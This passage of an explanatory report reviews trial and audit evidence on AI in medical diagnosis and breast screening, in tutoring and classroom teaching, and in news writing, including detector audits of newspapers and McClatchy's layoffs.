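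The result is disappointing because an earlier study at Penda's clinics had looked much more promising. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reported that clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in about 40,000 visits. In the new trial, expert reviewers also rated the AI group's diagnoses, treatment plans and notes more highly.

Better decisions might not affect patients much if most would have recovered anyway, as the low failure rate suggests. Some patients may also not take their medicine, or may have an illness that no primary care clinic can treat. Since failures were rare, the trial could also have missed a small benefit. Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital stays.

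Even a small benefit could be worth paying for, since the model cost about four cents per patient and spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower in the AI group. But the tool did not replace any labour, as the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

### When a doctor and a machine do worse than the machine

A doctor with a machine will do better than either alone only if the doctor can tell when the machine is wrong. Suppose a machine gets 90 of 100 cases right and a doctor gets 75 right. The doctor overrules 20 of the machine's answers, chosen no better than at random. The machine would be right in 72 of the 80 cases the doctor leaves alone, and the doctor would be right in 15 of the other 20. Together they would get 87 right, more than the doctor alone but fewer than the machine alone.

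If the doctor overruled only the machine's ten mistakes and got three-quarters of those cases right, the pair would score 97 or 98. The doctor's own accuracy is the same in both examples, which differ only in the answers the doctor overrules.

In one randomised trial using written cases, doctors with access to a language model diagnosed no better than doctors with ordinary reference materials. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors with reference materials. Models have since improved. In a study published in *Science* in April 2026, a model identified the correct diagnosis in 67.1% of cases and physicians in 50.0% to 55.3%, according to the medical reference service epocrates. The gap was largest when there was little information, as when a patient has just arrived. These studies tested reasoning from text, so they left out much of what a doctor learns by looking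 at the patient.

In the Kenyan trial, clinicians often did not fully follow the tool's good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had given its most serious type of warning, and rated 92% of the advice as safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in only about 20% of the cases and ignored it in 23%. The experts judged the clinicians' choice to follow or reject the advice unjustified in 72% of cases. A more accurate model would not help much if clinicians treated its warnings the same way.

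Patients can have similar difficulties. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes an experiment by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public read descriptions of illnesses and decided what care to seek. The language models could diagnose these illnesses accurately, but people who used them did no better than people who used other sources. Users may leave out symptoms that the model needs to make a diagnosis.

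The radiologists in MASAI were much better at deciding when to disagree with the software. They recalled only 39% of the women it ranked in roughly the top 1% for risk, and their false-alarm rate was about the same as under double reading. They read thousands of mammograms a year, and the software showed them exactly where to look. A clinician who receives a paragraph of advice about a feverish child, by contrast, has less to check it against.

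*Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that doctors with a chatbot made safer decisions than doctors without one, but took longer. *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (RheumNow, 2026) describes a trial in which a European-certified model for diagnosing joint and immune diseases saved time but did not improve accuracy. Whether AI saves time or improves decisions therefore seems to depend on the task and on how doctors use it.

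If AI continues to improve faster than doctors' ability to judge it, human review could start to reduce accuracy. Emanuel and co-authors predicted in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026 that AI alone would probably soon surpass both doctors and doctors using AI at five kinds of mental work, epocrates reported. The trials on real patients do not yet establish this for any of the five, because none left a randomly chosen group of patients in the care of AI alone.

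### Shortages, payment and liability

A shortage of radiologists is the clearest reason for automating breast screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains that in Germany, screening programmes produce hundreds of scans per radiologist every week, and guidelines now recommend also inviting women in their forties and early seventies. The British health department hopes a successful EDITH trial would free hundreds of radiologists and other specialists to see more patients, according to the engineering institution IET. In both countries, the stated purpose is to do more screening with the available staff. Employment data can show better than trials what has happened to radiologists' numbers and pay.

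The shortage is far worse in sub-Saharan Africa, which has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. With so few doctors in the region, even a tool that is worse than a doctor could help.

An evaluation in Scotland found that AI could also reduce the time affected women wait for their result from 14 days to three, according to *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*, a sponsored article in Times Higher Education. The software's developer took part in the evaluation.

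Payment rules can encourage or discourage the use of AI in diagnosis. Emanuel and co-authors point out that payment systems have no category for care without a clinician. A clinic that earns a fee for each scan a doctor reads could lose that fee by letting software clear the scan. A public screening programme that pays both its radiologists and its software supplier from one budget would keep the savings. This may be one reason the large screening trials are in European public programmes, though those programmes also use double reading and so have more readings to save.

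Liability is one reason to keep a person involved. Lång and colleagues describe the radiologist's final decision as a practical way to meet legal requirements, given the uncertainty about software that reads scans alone. The EU AI Act's requirement for human oversight will apply to medical devices only from August 2028. Vara argues that its monitoring of each site meets this requirement even if nobody looks at the individual scans. If regulators accept that argument, the requirement will not guarantee that a person sees every scan.

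### What patients accept

Of the 106,106 women who came for screening in MASAI, only 172, or about 0.2%, opted out of the trial. This suggests that AI did not alarm many of them, but it is weak evidence of approval, because women had to say at their appointment that they didn't want to participate, and those who stayed in knew that a radiologist would still read their scan. The EDITH researchers plan to interview a small number of women about their reasons for opting out and their views on AI in screening.

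The people who chatted with AMIE had a better opinion of AI afterwards. However, they were paid volunteers, and recruitment was so slow that the researchers raised the payment from $25 to $50. People who avoid chatbots are probably underrepresented in the results.

The Chinese trial provides better evidence because patients were randomly assigned to use the chatbot or not. On a five-point scale, patients who used PreA alone rated ease of communication with the specialist at 3.99, compared with 3.44 for those who did not use it. They also found the doctor more attentive, even though the consultation was shorter. Patients with high incomes and families visiting children's departments did not report a clear improvement in attentiveness. Patients knew whether they had used the chatbot, which could have affected their ratings.

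In Kenya, satisfaction was the same with and without AI, and patients never saw the tool's screen. Patients in each of these trials still had a human clinician, so the results provide little evidence of how people would react to a diagnosis that no clinician had checked, or to learning that software alone had missed their cancer.

### From a trial to routine use

By the time a long trial ends, its software is usually out of date. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared it with version 2.1 on Norwegian scans. Among women whose cancer was found at screening, the newer version gave the top score to 93.5% and the older one to 87.1%. For interval cancers, the two versions were almost equal, at about 45%. The upgrade would therefore send more of the detectable cancers to two radiologists but might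 not help much with those that screening now misses. The Kenyan trial used GPT-4o, which was also well behind the best models by the time the results appeared.

Staff and equipment also vary more in routine use. All the MASAI scans came from one manufacturer's machines, and radiologists at one centre in Malmö read them. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years of experience in breast imaging, and those with two years or less could not read scans alone. A hospital that adopts AI because it cannot find experienced radiologists may get worse results.

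Radiologists' behaviour can also change. In MASAI, AI increased the number of cancers detected by 20% among the first 80,000 women and by 29% in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to work with the software and come to trust it more. Lång and colleagues warn that trust could eventually turn into over-reliance. A trial that enrols women for 20 months may be too short to detect this.

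A trial also cannot determine what a hospital will do with the time it saves. MASAI's radiologists worked at the same centre throughout, regardless of which group's scans they were reading. A health service could respond to 92,000 fewer readings by shortening waiting times, inviting more women or cutting posts, and the medical results would not show which it had chosen.

Errors would also be harder to notice if nobody read the scans that software clears. In double reading, a disagreement between two radiologists can reveal a mistake within days, but with autonomous reading the first sign of a missed cancer may be a diagnosis a year or two later. Having radiologists recheck a random sample would reveal little, because cancers are so rare among low-risk scans. At the cancer rate radiologists found among such scans in MASAI, rechecking 5% of 100,000 cleared scans would take 5,000 readings and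 find about one cancer.

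## What trials show about AI in teaching

A pupil who lets a machine solve the problems gets them right without learning how. It therefore matters who does the work in teaching, unlike in medicine, where either a person or a machine can find a cancer as long as one of them does. For this reason, the better trials of AI in teaching end with a test that pupils take without any AI.

### Which parts of teaching researchers have tested

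Teachers explain material, answer questions, set and mark work, motivate pupils, supervise them during the day, and certify what they have learned. Most trials test AI at explaining and answering questions, and in many of these it also sets practice problems and comments on the answers. A few measure motivation as a secondary outcome. None of the main trials has left a class of children without an adult or let AI decide final grades.

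Researchers usually report the effects in standard deviations (SD). A gain of 0.1 SD moves a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile, and 0.3 SD to about the 62nd. Gains in education are usually small, with a median effect of 0.10 SD in a review of 747 trials of educational programmes cited by Contractor and Reyes (2026) in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They also pooled 14 experiments that compared students who had generative AI with students who had none. The average effect on unaided tests was 0.19 SD, with a plausible range from 0.08 to 0.29. Results from individual experiments ranged from slightly negative to more than 0.6 SD, so the average is a poor guide to any particular tool.

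### Better practice and worse exams

The best-known negative result comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). In autumn 2023, the researchers tested two AI tutors in maths classes with nearly a thousand pupils at a large high school in Turkey. Four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the term's curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and pupils practised on a set of problems and then took a closed-book exam with very similar ones.

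The classes differed only in the help pupils had while practising. Some had their textbook and notes, others had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and the rest had GPT Tutor. Both chatbots used GPT-4, but GPT Tutor had instructions to give hints and never the full solution. For each problem, teachers had also given it the correct solution and a list of common mistakes.

| Average score | Textbook and notes | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
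|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with help | 28% | 42% | 65% |
| Exam, without help | 32% | 27% | 32% |

Compared with pupils who had a textbook, pupils who used GPT Base scored almost half as high again in practice but 17% (0.19 SD) lower on the exam. Pupils who used GPT Tutor, which gave hints, scored more than twice as high in practice and no differently on the exam. The hints therefore avoided the harm but did not help pupils learn more.

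An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, considers two explanations for the harm. One is that the chatbot may have taught pupils wrong methods, since it gave the right answer only 51% of the time when asked for one. But the chatbot's flawed reasoning on a practice problem did not make pupils measurably worse at the matching exam problem.

The other explanation is that pupils copied the chatbot's answers. Pupils know arithmetic fairly well, so anyone who read its solutions should have caught calculation errors more easily than reasoning errors. But both kinds of error lowered practice scores by about the same amount. The messages also show copying. Pupils using GPT Base mostly just asked for the answer, while those using GPT Tutor increasingly asked for help or tried the problem themselves first.

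To solve a practice problem alone, a pupil has to choose a method, carry it out and notice if it fails. The exam tests these steps, and a pupil who copies an AI's answer has practised none of them. Better models won't fix this, and because they make fewer mistakes in school maths than GPT-4 did, they may make copying more tempting.

Pupils also misjudged the chatbot's effect on them. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they had. Asking pupils whether the chatbot was helping would therefore have given a school no reason to withdraw it.

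### Using AI to explain or to do the work

Contractor and Reyes got a more favourable result with an ordinary chatbot. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen group could use AI. That group scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 SD) on a test taken without AI straight afterwards. A week later the advantage was 3.9 points (0.21 SD), though chance could more easily explain a difference of that size. Some students, more of them in the AI group, broke the rules during the first test, but nobody did in the second. Leaving out everyone who admitted breaking the rules cuts the first effect to 0.15 SD.

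Contractor and Reyes explain the conflicting results with a model of how a student divides effort. Reading and writing both build knowledge, and writing also produces the essay that earns the grade. AI can make reading more productive by explaining difficult passages. It can also write the essay, so the grade no longer depends on the student's own work. A student who cares mostly about the grade will put less effort into both reading and writing. Whether AI helps students learn depends on whether the gain from more productive reading is larger than the loss from reduced effort.

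The chat logs fit this account. Most students who used AI asked it to explain things, and they were still ahead of the comparison group a week later. The 9% who had it do the work submitted by far the best essays, 1.5 standard deviations above the comparison group, but their unaided essays a week later were no better than anyone else's. This group was very small, and its members chose to use AI this way, so they may have been less interested in learning to begin with.

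Experiments that randomly steer students towards one kind of use are more reliable on this point. Contractor and Reyes found six, including the Turkish one. In four of them, steering students towards explanations and hints raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In one of the other two, students who received written advice on using ChatGPT to learn pasted in fewer questions but did no better in the exam. Designing the tool not to give answers may therefore work better than advising students not to ask for them.

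The experiment was also unlikely to detect another possible harm, which is that students use AI to finish early and study less. Nobody could leave until 50 minutes into the session, and most students spent the full 35 minutes on the task. At home they can stop as soon as the work is done. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examines logs from ALEKS, a commercial maths platform, and concludes that generative AI has reduced both the time students spend on problems and how much they learn from them. It was not a randomised trial, and four of its authors work for the company that owns ALEKS. But a study of Chinese secondary pupils that Contractor and Reyes cite found something similar. The loss in exam scores was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest, and AI users who spent as long on homework as other pupils scored as well as they did.

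### AI compared with human teachers and tutors

These experiments compared using AI with not using it. To find out whether AI could take over a teacher's task, researchers have to compare it with a person doing that task.

In a trial published in 2025, Gregory Kestin and co-authors compared an AI tutor with classroom teaching in a Harvard physics course. For one lesson, half of the 194 students worked at home with the tutor while the other half attended class, and the groups swapped for the next lesson. In class, students solved problems together and got feedback, which made it a tougher comparison than a lecture would have been. Students learned about twice as much with the AI tutor, based on tests taken right after each lesson.

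The AI tutor delivered a lesson that a teacher had designed, so the trial did not test AI against a teacher's expertise. KQED reports that Kestin gave the tutor the same activities and feedback notes he had prepared for the class, and set it to make students try each problem before it revealed the answer. According to the Harvard Gazette (2024), his team suggested that AI could introduce new material before class, leaving class time for harder problems and group work.

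AI tutors needed less preparation in a larger trial by the company Handshake AI, where they ran on general-purpose models with two short sets of instructions. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) gave 2,383 people a practice test for the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school. Participants then spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with an expert human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated videos, before taking a second test.

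People with an AI tutor improved by about six percentage points more than those who watched videos, or less than two extra correct answers out of 27. The AI-tutored group improved by 0.6 points less than people with a human tutor. The researchers had decided to treat any difference within about four points as equivalent, and the plausible range, from 2.2 points worse to 1.0 better, fell well inside that limit. They could not establish equivalence for the verbal half of the exam alone. Participants were mostly students aged 18 to 23, and the researchers removed anyone who made little effort, so they were easier to teach than reluctant 13-year-olds would be.

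Google and Eedi, a British maths platform, tested AI with pupils of about that age. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes the trial, in which 165 pupils at five schools worked through maths questions online. When a pupil got one wrong, the platform offered either a prewritten hint or a text chat. The chat was with either a human tutor or Google's model LearnLM, and a human tutor checked each of LearnLM's messages before the pupil saw it.

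Pupils who had chatted with the supervised AI answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after a chat with a human tutor alone and 56.2% after a hint. The plausible range for the 5.5-point difference between the AI and the human tutor runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better for the AI, so it may have had no advantage over the human tutor alone.

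The tutors approved 74% of the AI's messages unchanged, and a later review found only five factual errors in 3,617 messages. When the tutors did make changes, they were mostly responding to how the pupil was feeling. The pace of the conversation accounted for 44% of their changes. The AI kept asking probing questions after pupils had lost patience, and the tutors stepped in before the pupils gave up. Another 20% of the changes adjusted the tone.

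With Tutor CoPilot, a person writes to the pupil and AI suggests what to write. *Tutor CoPilot* (2024) reports a trial with about 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils in the United States, in which pupils whose tutors had the tool were four percentage points more likely to master a lesson's topic. The tool cost about $20 per tutor a year. But the researchers roughly estimate that a full year with it would raise pupils' scores on a standard end-of-year test by only 0.024 standard deviations, which suggests that mastery of a lesson's topic is much easier to improve than a year's progress in maths.

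### AI in lessons that teachers run

In the trials with the most pupils, teachers used AI as part of their own courses. One of the first took place in Edo State, Nigeria, where the World Bank ran a six-week after-school programme. Pupils in their first year of senior secondary school practised English with Microsoft Copilot under a teacher's guidance. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues report a gain of 0.31 standard deviations, but the test also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, which the programme taught directly. The gain in English alone was 0.24 standard deviations. The comparison group had no after-school lessons, so the extra hours of English may account for much of the effect.

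A trial in Sierra Leone avoided this problem by keeping lesson time the same. For eight weeks, teachers in half of 48 maths classes used Google's Gemini in about half of their lessons, with pupils working in pairs. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google and Fab AI, reports a gain of 0.26 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.03 to 0.49. Google equates this to between 1.2 and 1.7 years of extra schooling. That figure is large mainly because pupils in poorer countries typically progress slowly, and it does not mean that they learned a year's worth of maths in eight weeks.

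Stronger pupils gained more. The estimated gain was about 0.45 standard deviations (SD) for a pupil who started one SD above the average, and about 0.06 SD for a pupil who started one SD below it. Google's team suspects that low motivation and weak reading held the weaker pupils back.

The trial also shows how much pupils' use of an AI tutor can depend on their teachers. Typically, only about 5% of people use a new educational tool when it is optional. In Sierra Leone, 69% of pupils used Gemini for the full 12 hours requested, probably because teachers had planned lessons around it.

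*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) describes the longest of these trials, which covered 55 courses between spring 2025 and spring 2026. The researchers let instructors build whatever AI tools they thought would help their students, and randomly chose which courses would start at once and which a term later. Many instructors built tutors that asked questions instead of giving answers, while others had AI play the customers or managers in a business case. Exam scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.06 to 0.59.

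Li and colleagues attribute their success to the instructors' knowledge of their own classes. Newer models could also explain some of the difference from the Turkish result. So could the instructors' effort, since someone who redesigns a course may teach it better with or without AI. The trial was too small to show which tools worked. The researchers found no effect on students' engagement or satisfaction, so there is no sign that AI took over motivating them. It may have taken over answering some of their questions, as one instructor noticed fewer emails and office-hour visits.

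The table sets the trials side by side. The tests differed too much for small differences between rows to mean anything.

| Trial | Participants | Length | AI compared with | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, GPT Base | Nearly 1,000 in the whole trial | Four sessions | Textbook and notes | −0.19 SD |
| Turkey, GPT Tutor | As above | Four sessions | Textbook and notes | −0.01 SD |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 | 35 minutes | Web and readings | +0.28 SD, +0.21 SD a week later |
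| Harvard physics | 194 | Two lessons | Active class | About twice the gain |
| StudentBench | 2,383 | One hour | Human tutor | −0.6 points |
| Google and Eedi | 165 | May to June 2025 | Human tutor | +5.5 points |
| Tutor CoPilot | About 1,800 pupils | About two months | Tutor without AI | +4 points |
| Nigeria | 759 | Six weeks | No extra lessons | +0.24 SD |
| Sierra Leone | 1,763 | Eight weeks | Ordinary lessons | +0.26 SD |
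| 19 universities | 7,200 | One term | Courses without AI | +0.32 SD |

Companies with an interest in the result ran several of these trials, so the findings call for caution. Dropouts can also bias the results. In a British trial of the AI tutor Medly, which prepares pupils for the GCSE science exams they take at about 16, users scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than pupils who revised as usual. But *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports that 31% of the 929 pupils never took the final test, with more dropouts in the comparison group than in the AI group. If the pupils who left differed between the groups, the estimate could be too high or too low.

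### Use outside the trials

Pupils have adopted AI faster than schools have. Contractor and Reyes cite figures showing that people of college age send nearly half of all messages to ChatGPT, and that more than a quarter of those messages relate to learning. Most of this use resembles GPT Base more than GPT Tutor, because an ordinary chatbot gives pupils the answer when they ask. FutureEd quotes one of the researchers behind the ALEKS study, who worries that the same "cognitive surrender" is happening in writing and science.

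Teachers mostly use AI before and after lessons. In the OECD's 2024 survey of lower secondary teachers, about one in three had used it for work in the previous year. Of those, around two-thirds had used it to plan lessons or activities, and only about a quarter to assess or mark pupils' work. So teachers first hand over tasks that pupils don't see and that teachers can easily check.

A few schools go much further. At Alpha School, a private chain that began in Austin, Texas, children spend about two hours a day on academic software, much of it adaptive practice rather than a chatbot. Adults called guides motivate and supervise them but don't teach academic subjects. The school says its pupils score among the top few percent in the country on standardized tests.

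Those scores are weak evidence about the software. Fees at the Austin campus are around $40,000 a year, and children whose parents can pay that tend to do well at any school. Measuring each child's progress instead of the final score removes only part of the problem, since such families can also pay for help at home. If a campus had more applicants than places and admitted children by lottery, researchers could compare those who got in with those who didn't. Until someone does this, Alpha provides little evidence about whether conventional lessons are necessary, though it does show that some parents will pay for a school without them.

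Estonia began giving upper secondary pupils and teachers access to AI tools in 2025. South Korea introduced AI textbooks in March that year, but its parliament withdrew their status as official textbooks in August after parents and teachers objected. Schools could return to ordinary textbooks quickly because they still had them and teachers who knew how to use them.

### Cost and shortage

The price of individual tuition is the strongest economic reason to use AI. Northcutt and colleagues put the market rate for a human GRE tutor at $75 an hour. The cheapest AI tutor in their trial used about seven cents of computing per session, and its pupils' gains were statistically equivalent to those of pupils with human tutors. Two hours a week over a 36-week school year would cost $5,400 with a human tutor and about $5 with the AI tutor.

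Hardly any school offers every pupil $5,400 worth of tuition, so for most pupils an AI tutor would replace no one. It competes with private tutors, whose customers can switch without asking a school or a ministry. Having tutors check the AI's work would bring back much of the cost. A tutor who costs $75 an hour and supervises five chats at once still costs $15 per pupil per hour. Most of the tutors in the Google and Eedi trial chose being able to support several pupils at once as the AI's most useful feature. If demand for tuition stayed the same, fewer tutors would then be needed.

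Teacher shortages matter more in poor countries. In Sierra Leone, abolishing school fees greatly increased enrolment, but qualified teachers remain scarce, especially in rural areas, and fewer than two-thirds of pupils finish junior secondary school. The government sees technology as one way to close the gap. The trial results from Harvard and Turkey are irrelevant to a child who would otherwise have no maths teacher. But the Sierra Leone trial does not show what Gemini could do in a school without teachers, because teachers in the trial schools received five to six hours of training and planned the lessons themselves.

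### Looking after children and certifying results

Schools also look after children while their parents work, as the closures of 2020 showed. Even if AI explained everything perfectly, a class of 13-year-olds would still need an adult in the room. The number of adults a school employs therefore depends much more on the number of children and the size of classes than on who does the explaining. Even in the Turkish experiment, a teacher and another member of staff stayed in every class to keep pupils off other websites.

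The adult doesn't have to be a qualified teacher, though. By Autor and Thompson's reasoning about expert tasks, a school that left explanation to software could hire supervisors who know less about the subject and pay them less. Displacement could then lower pay and qualifications in schools without reducing the number of jobs. Knowing when a child is about to give up is also a skill, however, and in the tutoring evidence it was the skill human tutors used most when they corrected the AI.

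AI has made certification harder. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the students who delegated their essays to AI got the highest ratings but seem to have learned little from the work. A teacher can no longer treat an essay written at home as good evidence of what a pupil knows. Supervised exams solve this, but someone has to set and supervise them, so AI may add to the human work of certification.

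### What short trials leave open

Few of these trials followed students after the AI was gone, and the most direct follow-up came a week later. Li and colleagues observed whole terms, but few courses had used the tools for a second or third term. Enthusiasm for a new tool may fade, or teachers may get better at using it.

Small effects may also accumulate in ways that a trial of a few weeks can't detect. In maths, where each topic builds on earlier ones, a pupil who learns a little less by copying through one topic may find the next harder and have more reason to copy again. Or a poor exam result may prompt the pupil to change habits. Extrapolating from four sessions to a whole school career can't show which is more common.

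None of the trials measured whether schools later cut posts or teaching hours, and all of the school trials kept teachers or tutors involved. A separate question is whether teachers who stop planning lessons forget how to do it. In these trials, several tutors and teachers said they had learned from the AI new ways to explain things.

To test directly whether AI can replace teachers, researchers would have to randomly assign some classes to a teacher and others to AI with an adult who only supervises, continue this for at least a year, and test the pupils again some months later. Parents would also have to agree to the random assignment.

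## What article counts and newsroom records show about news writing

The trials in teaching did not measure whether schools cut jobs. Some news publishers have cut jobs while adopting AI, and because their articles are public, researchers can count the ones that machines wrote. It is harder to establish to what extent AI caused the cuts.

### Stories from templates

Programs wrote news before language models could. An editor wrote sentences with gaps in them, and the program chose among the sentences and filled the gaps from a table of figures. Suppose an invented company, Harlow Tools, reports these results:

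| | Second quarter | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | $23 million | |
| Profit per share | 46 cents | 42 cents (analysts' forecast) |
| Revenue | $212 million | $200 million (a year earlier) |

The program then applies fixed rules:

1. Profit per share is above the forecast, so the program picks the sentence for companies that did better than expected.
2. Revenue is 6% higher than a year earlier, so it picks "rose" instead of "fell".
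3. It inserts the figures: "Harlow Tools earned $23 million in the second quarter, or 46 cents a share, beating the 42 cents that analysts expected. Revenue rose 6% to $212 million."

The program has no information on why profit rose. If Harlow earned most of the profit by selling its head office, the story would still describe a good quarter unless an editor had written a rule for such sales.

The Associated Press (AP), a news agency, began using this method for company earnings stories in 2014. Its reporters had been writing roughly 300 of these stories a quarter, according to *AP uses automation to increase story output tenfold*. The software was soon writing more than 3,000, White reported in *Automated earnings stories multiply*, an AP announcement. An AP editor quoted in *AP boosts its automated earnings story output* (Roush, 2015) said that testing had turned up "a fair number of errors",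 which the agency and its suppliers then worked to remove.

Poynter (2015) reported that the automated stories led to no job cuts at AP, and an AP manager said that automation had freed 20% of staff time. These claims come from AP and its software supplier, but they are plausible because about nine in ten of the automated stories were new, even if the software took over all 300 of the old ones.

Elizabeth Blankespoor, Ed deHaan and Christina Zhu used AP's expansion as a natural experiment. AP added companies in stages, which helped them separate the effect of coverage from general changes in the market. They found that automated stories increased trading in a company's shares and made them easier to buy and sell (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017). IR Magazine's *Robo-journalism articles shine light on thousands of companies* reports that 57% of the companies had no previous coverage,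 and that their trading volume rose by 38% on average.

The stories contained only what the companies had already announced, so the extra trading probably came from the attention they drew, mostly from private investors. The researchers found no sign that prices adjusted to the news faster or slower. These findings are about older automated news, as newer programs write differently.

### What language models changed

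A template needs a table of data and a prewritten sentence for every situation an editor can foresee. A language model can start from ordinary text, such as a press release, a council transcript or a reporter's notes. It can summarise the text, translate it, rewrite it for another audience or draft an article from it. Much news begins as such text, so machines can now do far more of the writing.

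A language model can also invent a quotation, and an editor who doesn't check the story against its source may never notice. Mistakes in template stories are different because someone can trace them to the data or to a rule.

### An audit of American newspapers

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, examined 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. The team, mainly at the University of Maryland, collected the articles from RSS feeds, which automatically list new articles on many websites. This leaves out most papers without a feed and all print-only articles.

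The researchers ran each article through Pangram, a commercial detector that looks for patterns typical of language models. It labels a text as human-written, AI-generated or mixed. A text is mixed if Pangram classifies some passages as human-written and others as AI-generated, both with high confidence. Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and 3.9% mixed, or 9.1% together.

The share varied widely between papers:

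| Articles | Share labelled AI-generated or mixed |
|---|---|
| All | 9.1% |
| Papers with a circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Papers with a smaller circulation | 9.3% |
| In English | 8.0% |
| In other languages, mostly Spanish | 31.0% |

Weather articles had the highest AI scores of any topic, while articles about war and crime scored low. AI rates varied by owner, from below 1% to above 15%. One title, *Argonaut*, consisted entirely of AI articles under the names of invented reporters. Since large papers use less AI and have more readers, probably well below 9% of news reading involves machine-written text.

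False positives cannot explain the result. Pangram's makers put its false-positive rate on news at about 0.001%, and a separate test by Jabarian and Imas found 0.08%. Several Pangram employees co-wrote the audit, so the most useful check is one that anyone could repeat. The detector flagged five (0.1%) of 5,029 newspaper opinion pieces published before December 2022, when ChatGPT had only just been released. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 190 articles in the main collection, where it flagged 17,059.

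Russell and colleagues also tried a second detector, GPTZero, on a thousand articles. Its results matched 98.4% of Pangram's human labels and 78.4% of its AI labels. If those rates held for the whole collection, GPTZero would flag about 8.6% of it as AI.

The detector is more likely to miss AI use than to flag human writing by mistake. In a survey that Russell and colleagues cite, over half of journalists used AI to edit their work and about a third used it to generate text. Light editing may leave no detectable pattern. The audit therefore measures how often news outlets publish machine-written text, which is narrower than how often journalists use AI.

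It also doesn't show who did the reporting. Press Gazette reported that 76.1% of flagged articles with a long quotation contained at least one such quotation that a person seemed to have written. A reporter may have done the interview and let AI write it up, or AI may have rewritten a press release that already contained the quotation.

### Disclosure and errors

Readers of these articles seldom learn that AI was involved. Russell and colleagues checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found a disclosure in only seven. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI.

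The researchers also fact-checked 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written. They found at least one hallucination, a fluent but false or unsupported statement, in 41% of the AI-labelled articles and 5% of the human-labelled ones. The errors included invented quotations, wrong statistics and wrong dates. Small newsrooms use more AI and probably have fewer editors to catch mistakes, which may explain some of the gap. Models have also improved since the summer of 2025. Still, these articles were published, so any human checks had failed to remove the errors.

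### Later counts

Detectors have become more accurate since the audit. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version of Pangram, which flagged none of 9,687 English texts written by people and caught about 97% of texts written entirely by AI.

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked beyond news to the whole public web. They analysed more than five million pages and corrected for the detectors' errors. They estimate that in August 2026, 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited, and that the share had been growing by about eight percentage points a year since early 2025. The share was 27.5% on the sites with the fewest important links and 11.6% on the best-connected ones, a gap similar to that between small and large newspapers.

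Most of these pages are not news, so the 24% is not an update of the 9%. Visokay and colleagues also cite a count of new English-language articles in which the AI share levelled off between early 2025 and early 2026. The amount of AI text on the web can keep growing while its share of new articles stays the same, because old pages remain online.

In the summer of 2025, Pangram flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* for AI use, compared with 0.7% of their other articles. Most of the flagged writers were occasional contributors such as politicians and executives. A year later, Semafor checked 310 guest pieces from the same papers, and Pangram rated ten as at least 80% AI and another 40 as partly AI, or 16% in all (reposted in beSpacific's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, 2026). The earlier figure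 included staff columnists, who hardly used AI, so the true increase is smaller than the rise from 4.6% to 16% suggests.

Editors disagree about how much AI use to allow. *Top WSJ Editor Approves AI-Assisted Writing* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that *The Wall Street Journal* lets opinion contributors use AI without saying so. Nieman Lab then contacted 24 American papers, and none of the editors who replied would accept an AI-written piece (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense*).

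A ban is difficult to enforce against someone who denies using AI. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?*, describes an essay that the detector Pangram rated as more than 70% AI text. Its author says he wrote it himself. A detector with a tiny error rate gives a reliable average over thousands of articles, but it can't prove how someone wrote a particular essay.

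### McClatchy's layoffs

In 2026 McClatchy, an American chain of 30 newspapers, expanded its use of AI and cut its newsrooms. It introduced a "content scaling agent", which mainly summarises articles by its own staff. In September it laid off at least 90 unionised journalists and other media workers, according to *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). The *Idaho Statesman* lost ten of its 18 reporters and three of its four editors.

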